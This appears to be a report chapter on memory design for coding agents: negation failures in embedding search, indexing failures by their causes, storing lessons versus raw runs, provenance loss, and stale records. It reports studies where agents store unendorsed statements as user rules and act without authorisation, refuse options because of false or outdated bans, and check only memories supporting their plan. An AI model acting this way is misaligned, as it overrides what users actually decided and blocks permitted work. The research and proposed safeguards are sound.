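"Redis loses waiting jobs at a restart" and "Redis does not lose waiting jobs at a restart" have opposite meanings but almost the same words. An embedding model compresses each sentence into a single vector that mostly reflects its topic, so the two vectors are nearly the same. A search for either sentence then finds both, with little basis for ranking one above the other.

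*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) measured how well search models handle negation, using 2,556 pairs of short documents that differed in a negation. In one pair, steel replaced nickel coins everywhere "except in the United States and Canada" in one document, and everywhere including those countries in the other. Each document had a question that only that document could answer. A search model got credit for a pair only if it ranked the right document first for both questions, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

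None of the embedding models scored above 12 percent. They did worse than guessing because they tended to rank the same document first for both questions, which guarantees one mistake. Models that process the question and the document together did better, with a best score of 50.6 percent, but they are too slow to compare a question with every document in a large store.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6 percent and the best embedding model, GritLM-7B, scored 39.0 percent. General LLMs asked to rank the two documents scored much higher, with GPT-4o at 70.1 percent and o3-mini at 77.3 percent. Both LLMs are well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

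The weakness remained in more recent embedding models. In *Coverage Under Contradiction* (October 2026), Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues published about 63,000 pairs of documents, each consisting of a passage and a rewrite supporting the opposite claim. Where the rewrite changed less than 2 percent of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58 percent of pairs and a Jina model in 56 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from chance. BM25, a standard keyword search method, did so in 84 percent.

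That does not mean keyword search understands negation. A simple keyword method scored only 2 percent on the NevIR test because Weller and colleagues had told the question writers not to use words that appeared in only one of the documents. Keyword search can tell two documents apart when the query contains a word that only one of them has, and the rewritten passages probably lost some of those words. Keywords are still worth including for failure records because names such as "Redis" and exact error messages are good search terms.

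Ignoring negation does no harm when the aim is to find every record about an approach. A search for "move the queue to Redis" should return the failure on the old hosting plan as well as the success on the new one. But if the system shows the agent only the top result, the agent will miss one of these records, and either could rank first. A safer design stores the outcome and status in separate fields, retrieves several records by subject, and has an LLM read them and decide which apply.

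Queries that exclude a subject cause a different problem, because they can still retrieve documents about it. An agent told to avoid Redis might search for "ways to speed up a job queue without Redis", and the word "Redis" would bring up documents about Redis. Kim, Myung and Han (2026) ran 3,452 such queries in *E-SENS*, using four embedding models from OpenAI and Qwen. A document about the excluded subject appeared in the top five results for 73 to 89 percent of the queries.

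Their remedy uses GPT-4o mini to extract the excluded subject as a second query. The system then lowers the score of any document that resembles it:

> new score = similarity to the full query − β × similarity to the excluded subject

With β at 0.2, the share of result lists containing the unwanted document fell by 19 to 22 percentage points, while the share containing the correct document fell by at most 0.4 points. A larger β removes more unwanted documents but also more correct ones, since a correct document may mention the excluded subject in passing.

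This method is useful when an agent is looking for alternatives to Redis. Using it to check a plan against past failures would be a mistake, because it would lower the ranking of the records that explain what is wrong with Redis.

### Indexing a failure by what predicts it

Hammond (1986), in *Case-based Planning*, describes CHEF, a program that created Szechwan recipes by adapting earlier ones. When a recipe failed, CHEF worked out why and stored the failure under the features that would predict it, so it could find warnings without comparing whole texts.

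In one example, CHEF made a strawberry soufflé that fell. It traced the problem to the chopped strawberries, which had released liquid and upset the balance between liquid and raising agent. CHEF stored the failure under "fruit" and "soufflé", rather than "strawberry" and "soufflé", because its explanation used the rule that chopping any fruit releases liquid. It also linked the failure to liquid flavourings, because the liquid was the direct cause. Later requests for a raspberry soufflé and for a soufflé with kirsch, a liqueur, both retrieved the warning.

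The explanation also limited how far CHEF generalised. After stir-frying beef with broccoli made the broccoli soggy, CHEF gave the warning only when a dish involved stir-frying, meat and a crisp vegetable. "Broccoli" was too narrow an index and "vegetable" too broad, because the rule applied only to crisp vegetables. Hammond stresses that using such warnings to choose a recipe to adapt can work better than relying on overall similarity. For chicken with snow peas, the most similar recipe in memory was chicken with peanuts, but adapting it would have produced soggy peas. The warning led CHEF to the corrected beef and broccoli recipe instead.

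The job queue's failure similarly requires a set of features: a store that holds data only in memory, a restart, and data that the company must not lose. A record indexed by these features would also warn an agent that planned to keep customers' orders in Memcached, another in-memory store, even though the word "Redis" doesn't appear in the plan. Like the nogood for the job queue, the record would not rule out a Redis cache or, after the change of hosting plan, a Redis queue.

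CHEF looked for likely problems before it chose a recipe. Hammond's companion paper, *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures* (1986), calls this "anticipate and avoid", in contrast to planners that "create and debug". It worked because a request for a raspberry soufflé already contains both features that predict the failure. A request to "speed up the queue" contains no such features, so a coding agent would have to draft a plan first and then list the plan's features: where the data will be kept, whether it survives a restart, and what happens if it is lost.

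CHEF also had hand-written rules about cooking, which it used to determine where each explanation applied. A curator that uses an LLM has to infer the cause from logs, and it may generalise too far, as Opus 5 did with its rules about gems. The curator can check each feature by asking whether the failure would still have happened without it. For example, another in-memory store would also have lost the jobs, so the curator can leave "Redis" out of the index.

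## Keeping the raw history or the lesson drawn from it

A lesson is a general rule or summary inferred from one or more trajectories. Later agents often receive the lesson alone, so they can't check whether it follows from what happened.

For the job queue, the trajectory would contain the server's logs and every command from the move to Redis. The lesson might be "Redis loses waiting jobs at a restart if the hosting plan keeps no copy on disk." The trajectory is accurate but long, and most of its steps were unrelated to the failure. The lesson takes seconds to read, but its author had to guess which steps mattered.

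### Reflexion and ExpeL

Many systems that store lessons build on two designs, Reflexion and ExpeL. In Reflexion (Noah Shinn and colleagues, 2023), an agent that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. ExpeL (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2024) carries lessons over to new tasks. An agent retries a set of training tasks, and an LLM compares the failed attempts with the successful ones to write a list of rules. The LLM adds, edits and removes rules as it reads more attempts.

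ExpeL's results vary widely across recent tests. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found that its rules cut Llama-4-Scout's success in ALFWorld from 29.3 to 7.2 percent but raised Gemma-4-31B's from 72.7 to 96.7 percent. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* reports that the effects with DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranged from a loss of 5.3 points on PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting test, to a gain of 8.2 points in ScienceWorld. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, measured gains of 9.5 to 14.7 points on three benchmarks with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna. The weakest of these models had the worst result, but even a fairly recent one sometimes did better without the rules.

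### Lessons that get worse with each update

Such losses happen partly because an LLM rewrites its lessons as new experience arrives, and each rewrite can lose or distort something. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) isolated this step in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using puzzles from ARC-AGI in which a model must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. They chose 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least one of ten runs, and gave it the correct solutions whenever it updated its lessons. Its average success rate fell from 58.5 percent without memory to 55.1 percent after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5 percent after ten. By then, it failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs.

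The solutions were correct, so the damage came from the lessons. It also depended on how the model updated them. GPT-5.4 had solved a set of 19 puzzles without memory, and it still solved all of them when it wrote its lessons from the whole set at once. When it updated the lessons after every puzzle, its success rate fell to 52.6 percent by the tenth round.

Newer models' accuracy also declines, though not always below its starting point. Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78 percent without memory to a peak of 80, then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 percent and fell back to 48, so its memory was still useful at the end. Zhang and colleagues trace the faults to models grouping unlike experiences, dropping the conditions on a lesson, or fitting a rule too closely to a few similar examples. None of these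 results concerns failures in particular, but rewriting a failure record could introduce the same faults.

### How a wrong rule comes back

A wrong rule may return after it is deleted. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle they call error reproduction, in which a rule shapes a run and a model later infers the same rule from that run.

Suppose an agent misreads the Redis failure and stores the lesson "Redis loses data when it holds too many items." In the next session, an agent building a Redis cache reads this lesson, so it splits the data into small batches. The cache works, as it would have without the batches. An agent in a later session reads the trajectory, sees small batches followed by success, and writes "Keep Redis batches small to avoid losing data." Even if the team has deleted the original lesson by then, the mistake is back in the memory store, now apparently supported by a success.

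Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. A model also wrote new lessons from agents' runs, and the researchers traced which earlier lessons had been in context during those runs. In most of the six settings they examined, new lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because lessons about them would coincide with failure in every generation. The paper also does not report group sizes, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

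### Writing the guidance afresh

*More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes storing agents' trajectories but not the lessons drawn from them. Its system, Anti-Persistence, stores every run with its outcome. For each new task, it retrieves a few similar runs, may write guidance from them, and discards that guidance when the task ends. A wrong inference can still affect later sessions through the run it shaped, but agents in those sessions won't read the inference itself.

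The system can use the stored runs in four ways:

- Show the agent the runs themselves.
- Extract useful sequences of actions from successful runs.
- Write a broader plan from successful runs.
- Write warnings from up to five failed runs, with one successful run for contrast if there is one. The prompt asks for warnings of the form "do NOT do X because Y".

To choose between them, the system looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and computes a score for each method:

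> score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks it found, and n is how many of them used that method. A success earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 if writing the guidance took an extra LLM call. More similar and more recent tasks count for more in the average. The second term favours methods with little evidence. With ten similar tasks, a method used twice gets a bonus of 0.54, and one used four times gets 0.38. A method that failed early therefore gets another chance, which reduces the hot stove effect.

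Wang and colleagues tested this design in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three models. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, then attempted a separate set of test tasks with the memory frozen. The table gives the success rates after the tenth round, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| What the agent stored | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | Mean |
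|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trajectories, with fresh guidance for each task | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Trajectories alone | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Lessons alone | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |

Adding stored lessons to the trajectories lowered the mean by more than four points, though most of the drop came from the weakest model. With Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of the three, storing both worked better than storing trajectories alone and almost as well as writing fresh guidance. All three models are well behind the best of late 2026, and the pattern across them suggests that the advantage of discarding lessons may shrink further with stronger models.

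A more direct comparison was between discarding guidance and storing the same guidance for later tasks. In ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7 percent of tasks with the guidance discarded and 26.7 percent with it stored. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0 and 92.7 percent, a difference of four or five tasks out of 134. In WebShop, discarding was better by 12.3 points for Llama-4-Scout and 6.7 for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

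These results cover lessons of every kind. To compare the three kinds of written guidance, Wang and colleagues also had Qwen3-Coder-Next use a single kind for every task. Broader plans did best in ALFWorld and sequences of successful actions did best in WebShop, so warnings from failures were not the best fixed choice on either benchmark. Choosing a method for each task beat any fixed choice. When the system could choose, it used warnings for 14 to 29 percent of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Random choice would give 25 percent, so the system did not strongly prefer warnings.

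### Why a team might still store lessons

People can read and correct a stored lesson. A colleague who sees "Redis loses data when it holds too many items" can replace it with the real cause in a minute, and every later session benefits. If the model instead draws guidance from the raw log for each task and then discards it, the colleague has no lesson to correct. If the model misreads the log of the Redis failure the same way each time, it will repeat the mistake in every session.

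Trajectories also take up far more space. Zhang and colleagues found that raw trajectories performed well compared with stored lessons, but they don't consider trajectories a long-term solution, because the history grows without limit and agents need general rules to apply it to new problems.

In a small test in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, lessons helped an agent only when they were correct. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and web apps. It completed 23 percent without lessons, 40 percent with correct ones and 20 percent with deliberately wrong ones. The correct lessons helped much more than the wrong ones hurt, although 30 tasks are too few to rely on the exact figures.

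Testing a lesson before storing it can make it more likely to help. In Daedalus, one agent invents a practice task and another tries to solve it. After a failure, an LLM writes a lesson, and the solver tries again with the lesson in context. The system keeps the lesson only if the solver then succeeds three times in a row, and drops the task after eight failures. Every lesson starts from a failure, so this is one of the few results specifically about failures.

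With these lessons, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 44.3 to 60.2 percent in AppWorld and from 57.5 to 67.5 percent on customer-service tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 31.7 to 36.0 percent on business workflows. In AppWorld, an earlier version that stored lessons without testing them reached 54.5 percent, and the same version with testing reached 59.0 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

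The test is also less strict than it looks, because each failure gives the solver a new opportunity to succeed three times in a row. If the lessons are useless and the solver succeeds with probability p regardless, the chance that the system accepts one after the first failure is

> 1 − (1 − p³)⁷

This is 61 percent for a task that the solver completes half the time anyway, and 5.5 percent for one it completes a fifth of the time. A team that borrows the method should therefore test lessons on tasks that the agent almost never completes without help. The tasks must also be quick to repeat. The Redis lesson would qualify, because a test server can restart many times in an hour, but a lesson from one of Amazon's nineteen-hour runs would not.

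Testing lessons one at a time doesn't prevent errors when a model later merges them. In AppWorld, the success rate peaked after 90 practice sessions, then fell to about 54 percent as the collection of lessons grew. Edy and colleagues found that the model misstated the scope of some lessons when it merged a larger set.

### Linking each lesson to its run

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (November 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that keeps both the lesson and the evidence. It stores three linked layers: a short lesson, a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and the full trajectory. WikiTrace writes at most three lessons per run and never rewrites or merges them, which avoids the gradual damage from updates. Some lessons will contradict each other, and the agent has to decide between them.

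The agent starts each task with all the lessons in its context window and can open the other layers as files. It is instructed to open them when a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails. Suppose one lesson reads "Redis loses data when it holds too many items" and another reports that a large Redis cache worked well. The agent can open the failed run, find the restart just before the jobs disappeared, and see that the number of items did not cause the loss.

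The researchers compared WikiTrace with a version that had the same lessons but no links, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks. Average performance was 79.5 percent without memory, 87.0 percent with lessons alone and 90.2 percent with lessons and links. The links added only 17 percent to the cost per task. With GLM-5.3-flash on three of the sets, the corresponding averages were 71.2, 90.9 and 92.7 percent.

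They also counted how often an agent with memory failed a task that it usually solved without memory. This happened in 6.5 percent of cases with lessons alone and 4.5 percent with links. Some of these failures are due to chance, since rerunning the agent without memory produced a rate of 9.7 percent. An LLM judge examined 355 such failures across five memory systems and traced 52 percent to a stored item that the agent had followed. The most common fault, in 20 percent of all cases, was that the item was wrong.

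On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, lessons from failed runs alone led to better results than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both was best. But without links, lessons from failed runs caused the most failures on tasks the agent could already solve: 9.3 percent on PlanCraft and 9.4 percent on ScienceWorld. Links lowered these rates to 7.1 and 8.9 percent. In one PlanCraft task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a crafting procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent without links avoided the procedure and failed. The agent with links opened the successful run, saw that the procedure worked, and completed the task.

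Reading the evidence explains only part of the improvement, since WikiTrace also beat the unlinked lessons in runs where the agent opened no evidence. The instruction to question lessons may have made the agent more selective, since the agent reported using fewer lessons. A team could easily add that instruction to its own memory store. Even a perfect link shows only that a lesson was true of the original run, so the agent still has to check whether the hosting plan has changed.

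### Holding a lesson as a degree of belief

Another approach is to store a lesson with an estimate of how far to trust it. In BEAM, the system that Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, published in October, the estimate is a probability distribution over how likely the lesson is to help with the current task. They use the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α for favourable evidence and β for unfavourable evidence. Its average is

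> α / (α + β)

Both parameters start at 1, which gives an average of 0.5 and means that the system has no evidence yet. If BEAM only counted results, a lesson that helped in its only trial would have α = 2 and β = 1, for an average of 0.67. A lesson that helped in 97 of 100 trials would have α = 98 and β = 4, for an average of 0.96. A plain success rate would rank the first lesson higher, at 100 percent against 97.

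BEAM uses a small trained model to predict α and β from the task and the lesson, rather than keeping a count for each lesson. The same lesson can therefore have different values for different tasks. The Redis lesson should score high for moving a queue and low for caching web pages. The system then draws a random number from each lesson's distribution and gives the agent the lessons with the highest draws. With the counts above, the lesson with one trial would outrank the well-tested one in about 8 percent of draws, so new lessons get some chance of being tried.

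After the task, BEAM estimates what each lesson contributed by running the task again without it:

> contribution = result with all the lessons − result without this lesson

Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so the contribution is 1 if the lesson was necessary, 0 if it made no difference and −1 if it caused a failure. The system combines this contribution with the overall results to train the model that predicts α and β.

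Xu and colleagues tested BEAM on mathematics, science, philosophy, general knowledge and programming problems. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average score was 48.2 percent without memory, 49.5 percent with the best of five rival systems and 53.4 percent with BEAM. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figures were 48.6, 52.1 and 54.6 percent. Choosing lessons by similarity instead of belief lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks where they tried it. The results combine lessons from successes and failures, and the repeated runs would be expensive for long coding tasks.

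Warnings could be hard to score in this way. Suppose the Redis lesson keeps an agent from moving the queue to Redis on the old hosting plan, and the task passes its tests. BEAM runs the task again without the lesson, and the agent moves the queue. The tests still pass because none of them restarts the server. The lesson's contribution is then scored as 0, although it prevented a serious failure. The method needs tests that detect the failure the lesson warns about.

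It is also unsuitable for prohibitions. A random draw could leave the head of operations' order out of the agent's context, and a series of successful runs without the order would lower the system's estimate of its value, even though the order would still be in force.

### Losing track of who said it

A summary can keep what was said but omit who said it. "We should stay off Redis" is an order if the head of operations said it, but only a suggestion if the agent did. If both are stored in memory as "Do not use Redis", a later agent can't tell them apart.

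Zhan, Guo and colleagues measured this loss in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (August 2026), using AuthMem-Bench. They inserted statements into 50 customer-service conversations, each statement in two versions. In one version the user made the statement, and in the other it came from the assistant, a tool's output or a third party, and the user never endorsed it. An LLM then wrote memories from each conversation. In one example, a tool's output contained a third-party report that the user's home city was Asterhaven, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored this as "The user's home city is Asterhaven."

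The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model gave at least one statement more authority than its source had. The other combination stored none of the unendorsed statements. Overall, the models left out 74 percent of these statements, stored 8.2 percent with their source intact, and stored 17.8 percent as if they were the user's own or an established fact or rule. The models therefore lost the source of about two-thirds of the unendorsed statements they stored.

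Three of the types they tested are close to the ways a false ban could arise:

| Original statement | What it became | Share of all cases | Share of stored statements |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A procedure from an outside source | A standing rule | 34.2% | 85.5% |
| An assistant's suggestion | The user's decision | 13.0% | 47.4% |
| A tool's observation | The user's decision | 2.4% | 70.2% |

None of these tests involved bans, but the same errors would turn ordinary remarks into bans. If a hosting company's help page advises customers not to run queues in Redis, a model could store "Rule: do not run queues in Redis." If an agent suggests avoiding Redis for now and the user changes the subject, the memory could become "The user decided against Redis." Later agents would then refuse to reconsider Redis, even though the user never ruled it out.

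Losing a statement's source affects what agents do. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a stored statement without its source, followed by a request that depended on it. The models acted on the statement about as often when the user had never endorsed it (50.3 percent of cases) as when the user had made it (49.4 percent). Adding the source to the sentence, as in "A third-party report says that...", lowered the rate of unauthorised actions only to 40.5 percent. A separate label showing whether the user had authorised the statement, with an explanation of what each label permits, lowered it to 5.8 percent, and combining the label with the source lowered it to 2.7 percent.

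A model can also assign the labels. In a full test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, Qwen3.7-Max read the conversation and identified the message behind each memory, and a fixed rule chose the label based on the speaker. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while authorised tasks succeeded about as often as before. For coding agents, this suggests storing each ban with a separate field for its speaker, and accepting the type "prohibition" only if that speaker is entitled to issue one.

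Labels can't help with an order that was never stored. When users themselves gave a standing instruction in AuthMem-Bench, the models failed to store it in 19 percent of cases. The head of operations' order should therefore be written into the instruction file, in the original words and with a name and date, instead of depending on an agent to pick it out of a conversation.

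## When a recorded reason no longer holds

A record can mislead an agent after circumstances change, even if its exact words, author and date are preserved. In the running example, the company moves to a new hosting plan in July. If nobody updated the notes from March, they would still match the logs they came from, but an agent that followed them would keep the queue in PostgreSQL for a reason that no longer applied.

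### What makes a record stale

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, defines a stale memory by comparing it with the newest evidence. For the job queue, the comparison involves four things:

- The source is the log of 3 March, which shows jobs disappearing at every restart. It never changes.
- The memory is a line that an agent derived from the log: "Do not run the job queue in Redis, because it loses jobs at a restart."
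- The provenance link leads from the memory to the log. It never changes either, because the memory will always have come from that log.
- The current record is the newest one with authority on the question. At first this is the log. From 9 July it is decision record 19, which reports 20 restarts without a lost job.

A memory is stale when the current record no longer supports it. The Redis memory became stale on 9 July, although its text, source and link did not change. An agent that follows the link to the log will still find full support for the ban, so it also has to look for newer evidence.

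That evidence may be a fact nobody has recorded. The new hosting plan removed the reason for the ban before the team tested Redis, and until that test an agent could have learned this only from the plan's documentation.

A record that was wrong from the start, such as "Redis loses data when it holds too many items", needs a different repair from a stale one. The team should correct it and review any decisions based on it. A stale record was a sound basis for decisions at the time, and it still explains past choices, such as why the team avoided Redis that spring.

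An agent that refuses to set up a Redis cache because the queue failed is applying a correct, current record outside its scope. A clearer statement of scope might prevent this mistake, but newer evidence about the queue would not.

Nakayashiki's definition also covers some records that were wrong from the start. In the study's main scenario, the newer record attributes a bad result to an error in the original analysis, while in another, a supplier really has improved. Agents followed the outdated memory about equally often in both scenarios.

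### Six memories and two checks

In the main scenario, a language model manages growth for a fictional software company and inherits six one-line memories. According to one of them, a discount brought in 31 percent more new accounts but cut renewals by 12 points and should not be used again. The agent learns that a competitor has lowered its prices and that fewer new customers are getting started with the product. It states a plan and names up to two memories whose source records it wants to see. Three simulated days later, the competitor cuts prices again, which makes a discount tempting. The agent then chooses one of five actions.

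In half of the runs, the ban on discounts is still sound. In the other half, a newer analysis shows that the reported drop in renewals was a mistake and includes approval for discounts as a response to price competition. The agent sees that analysis whenever it asks the archive for the source of the discount memory, so it can miss the correction only by using both checks on other things.

Nakayashiki tested Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. The models checked the discount memory in 20.1 percent of runs, and in 23.1 percent when the experiment was repeated with new wording. Picking two memories at random would have included it 33.3 percent of the time. When neutral text replaced the bad result and the ban, the models checked the same memory in 66.9 and 72.9 percent of runs. A warning that looked settled therefore made them less likely to examine the evidence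 behind it.

Agents followed the outdated ban in 77.3 percent of runs in the main scenario, 74.7 percent with the new wording, and 74.7 percent in the scenario about choosing a supplier. Nakayashiki then kept the number of checks at two but made one of them a check of the outdated ban. The table shows how many decisions agreed with the current record.

| Experiment | Agent chose both checks | One check forced onto the ban |
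|---|---:|---:|
| Main scenario | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Choosing a supplier | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Choosing a supplier, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Main scenario, ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The correction to the supplier scenario removed a three-day deadline that made no sense for a supplier that needed six weeks to start.

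Agents accepted the newer record once they saw it. In the main scenario, they decided correctly in all 32 runs where they chose to check the ban, but in only 2 of the other 118. In a later test, forcing agents to check the ban produced 145 correct decisions out of 150, while forcing them to check some other memory produced 35, little better than the 24 when they chose freely. When the ban was still valid, agents almost always respected it, with or without the forced check.

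In one published run, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to improve the messages that new users see. It asked for the sources of the memories about messaging and onboarding, both of which supported that plan. It also cited damage to renewals as a reason against discounts, but did not check that claim. An earlier study by Nakayashiki found the same preference for checking whatever supports the current plan. A coding agent with this habit would verify its notes on slow PostgreSQL queries but accept "Redis loses jobs" without checking it.

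How often the ban gets checked varies between models and between tests of the same model. Opus 5 never checked it in the main scenario. Sonnet 5 checked it in 76 percent of runs, but in only 36 percent of runs in a later test with the same scenario. Among the ten other models, gpt-oss-120b and Hunyuan HY3 never checked it, while Grok 4.6 checked it in 88 percent of runs. All 16 models date from August 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

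### More checks, dates and one added sentence

Nakayashiki next varied the number of checks, using the original six models.

| Checks allowed | Agent checked the ban | Expected from random choice |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Agents will check a ban, but only after they have checked the memories behind their plan. When agents had four checks, making them use one on the ban raised the share of correct decisions by only 10.7 percentage points. A coding agent can often read a file in seconds, so it may have enough checks on a small project. An agent with hundreds of inherited notes is closer to the case with two checks.

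Showing dates did not measurably increase how often agents checked the outdated ban. Nakayashiki listed the date of the latest source record next to each memory, and three of the six memories had a newer record. Agents checked the outdated ban in 15.3 percent of runs with the dates and 19.3 percent without them. The difference could be due to chance, and the test was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. With the dates, agents more often checked a different memory that also had a newer record. The instructions also said the archive held the "original" record for each memory, which may have led some agents to expect nothing new there.

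A simple calculation suggests why dates are a weak guide. Let p be the chance that a record is stale and L the loss from following it if it is. Skipping the check then has an expected cost of

> p × L

Suppose a note about PostgreSQL settings has a 30 percent chance of being stale, but the agent would discover the mistake within an hour. Using the note without checking it would lose at most 0.3 hours on average. A note ruling out Redis may have only a 10 percent chance of being stale, but if it is, the agent would miss out on a faster queue that could save 40 hours. Following that note without checking it would lose 4 hours on average. A note's date helps estimate the chance that it is stale (p), but not the time lost if it is (L).

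Agents did improve with a one-sentence instruction to "prefer inherited memories that state a limit or prohibition" on any of the possible actions. Nakayashiki tested it with three such memories in the store, one of them outdated. With two checks, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. With a single check, agents picked the outdated memory in 43.7 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent without the instruction. Choosing at random among the three limits would give 33 percent, so most of the benefit came from looking at limits at all. A similar instruction to prefer the oldest memories had no effect.

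The perfect score depends on how Nakayashiki built the test. The outdated ban always blocked the tempting action, so the limit that mattered most to the decision was also the stale one. In 296 of 300 runs with two checks, agents checked that ban and the onboarding memory. They almost never checked the limit on referral rewards. If that limit had been the outdated one, agents given the same sentence would have missed it nearly every time. One author wrote all the scenarios and ran all the repeats. The study also does not measure how often real records go stale.

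Even so, the sentence is easy enough to try. In an instruction file it could read: "Before you rule out an option because of a recorded ban, check that the reason for the ban still holds." It applies when an option looks attractive but an old note rules it out, which is when a stale ban does the most harm.

### Noticing that new information undoes an old record

Nakayashiki's newer records explicitly withdrew the old ones, but real changes often come without such a statement. A developer might ask an agent to update the billing details for a new hosting plan without mentioning Redis, the queue or the decision that depended on the old plan.

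*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tests whether models notice this kind of change. It uses 400 scenarios about everyday life, with the relevant messages hidden in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In one scenario, a user cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but the assistant should stop making plans that assume they cycle. In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another. The broken leg undermines the cycling in this way, just as the new hosting plan undermines the ban on Redis.

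Each scenario comes with three requests. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second has the false premise that it does, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that mentions neither fact, such as one for this week's commuting plan. The table averages results across the two kinds of scenario.

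| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

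Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, could identify an outdated fact when asked directly, but it usually accepted the false premise when a request assumed the fact was still true. People build recorded failures into their requests, so the same could happen when someone asks "Since Redis loses our jobs, how else can we speed up the queue?" after Redis has stopped losing them. Indirect changes were also harder. On direct questions, Gemini scored 92 percent when both messages concerned the same fact, but 69 percent when one fact undermined another. The exact scores are weak evidence about current coding agents, because these models are well behind the best of late 2026 and the scenarios are not about failures.

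LightMem, an existing memory system, can retrieve new information and still fail. It retrieved the newer message for 77.5 percent of the direct questions and requests with false premises. When it retrieved that message for a request with a false premise, it still failed 99 percent of the time. The problem started when LightMem stored the new message. It found the matching old memory among its three closest entries in 60.5 percent of cases, but classified only 3.3 percent of those old memories as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in the store with nothing to show which was current.

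Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to settle the conflict at that earlier point. When new information arrives, an LLM looks for old memories on the same subject and on subjects the change might affect. For each one, it decides whether to keep it, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the present state as unknown. Later answers can rely only on active memories. The "unknown" option is useful for the job queue because on the day of the move nobody knows whether the new hosting plan is safe for Redis.

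CUPMem's overall score is impressive for a model as weak as GPT-4o-mini, but the same researchers designed both the system and the test. It also did much worse when it had to apply the new fact unprompted than when a request mentioned the old one.

### Withdrawing whatever rested on it

If a fact changes, any conclusion that depended on it should be rechecked. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store these dependencies as links between memories. They describe their system as a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. Doyle and de Kleer developed the same idea for formal programs.

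For the job queue, the chain might be:

The hosting plan keeps no copy of Redis data on disk. This fact supports the claim that a Redis queue would lose jobs at a restart, and the decision to keep the job queue in PostgreSQL relies on that claim.

When the agent learns about the new plan, an LLM compares this information with the stored memories and finds the one it directly replaces. PACMI marks that memory as "superseded" and follows its links. The claim about lost jobs becomes "needs verification", and the decision to stay with PostgreSQL becomes "historical only". Memories without a link to the changed fact stay active, even if they also mention Redis.

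Following links is safer than withdrawing everything that looks similar, but the last step goes too far for a team's decisions. Nobody has yet decided to leave PostgreSQL, so it would be better to mark the decision "needs verification" until somebody reviews it.

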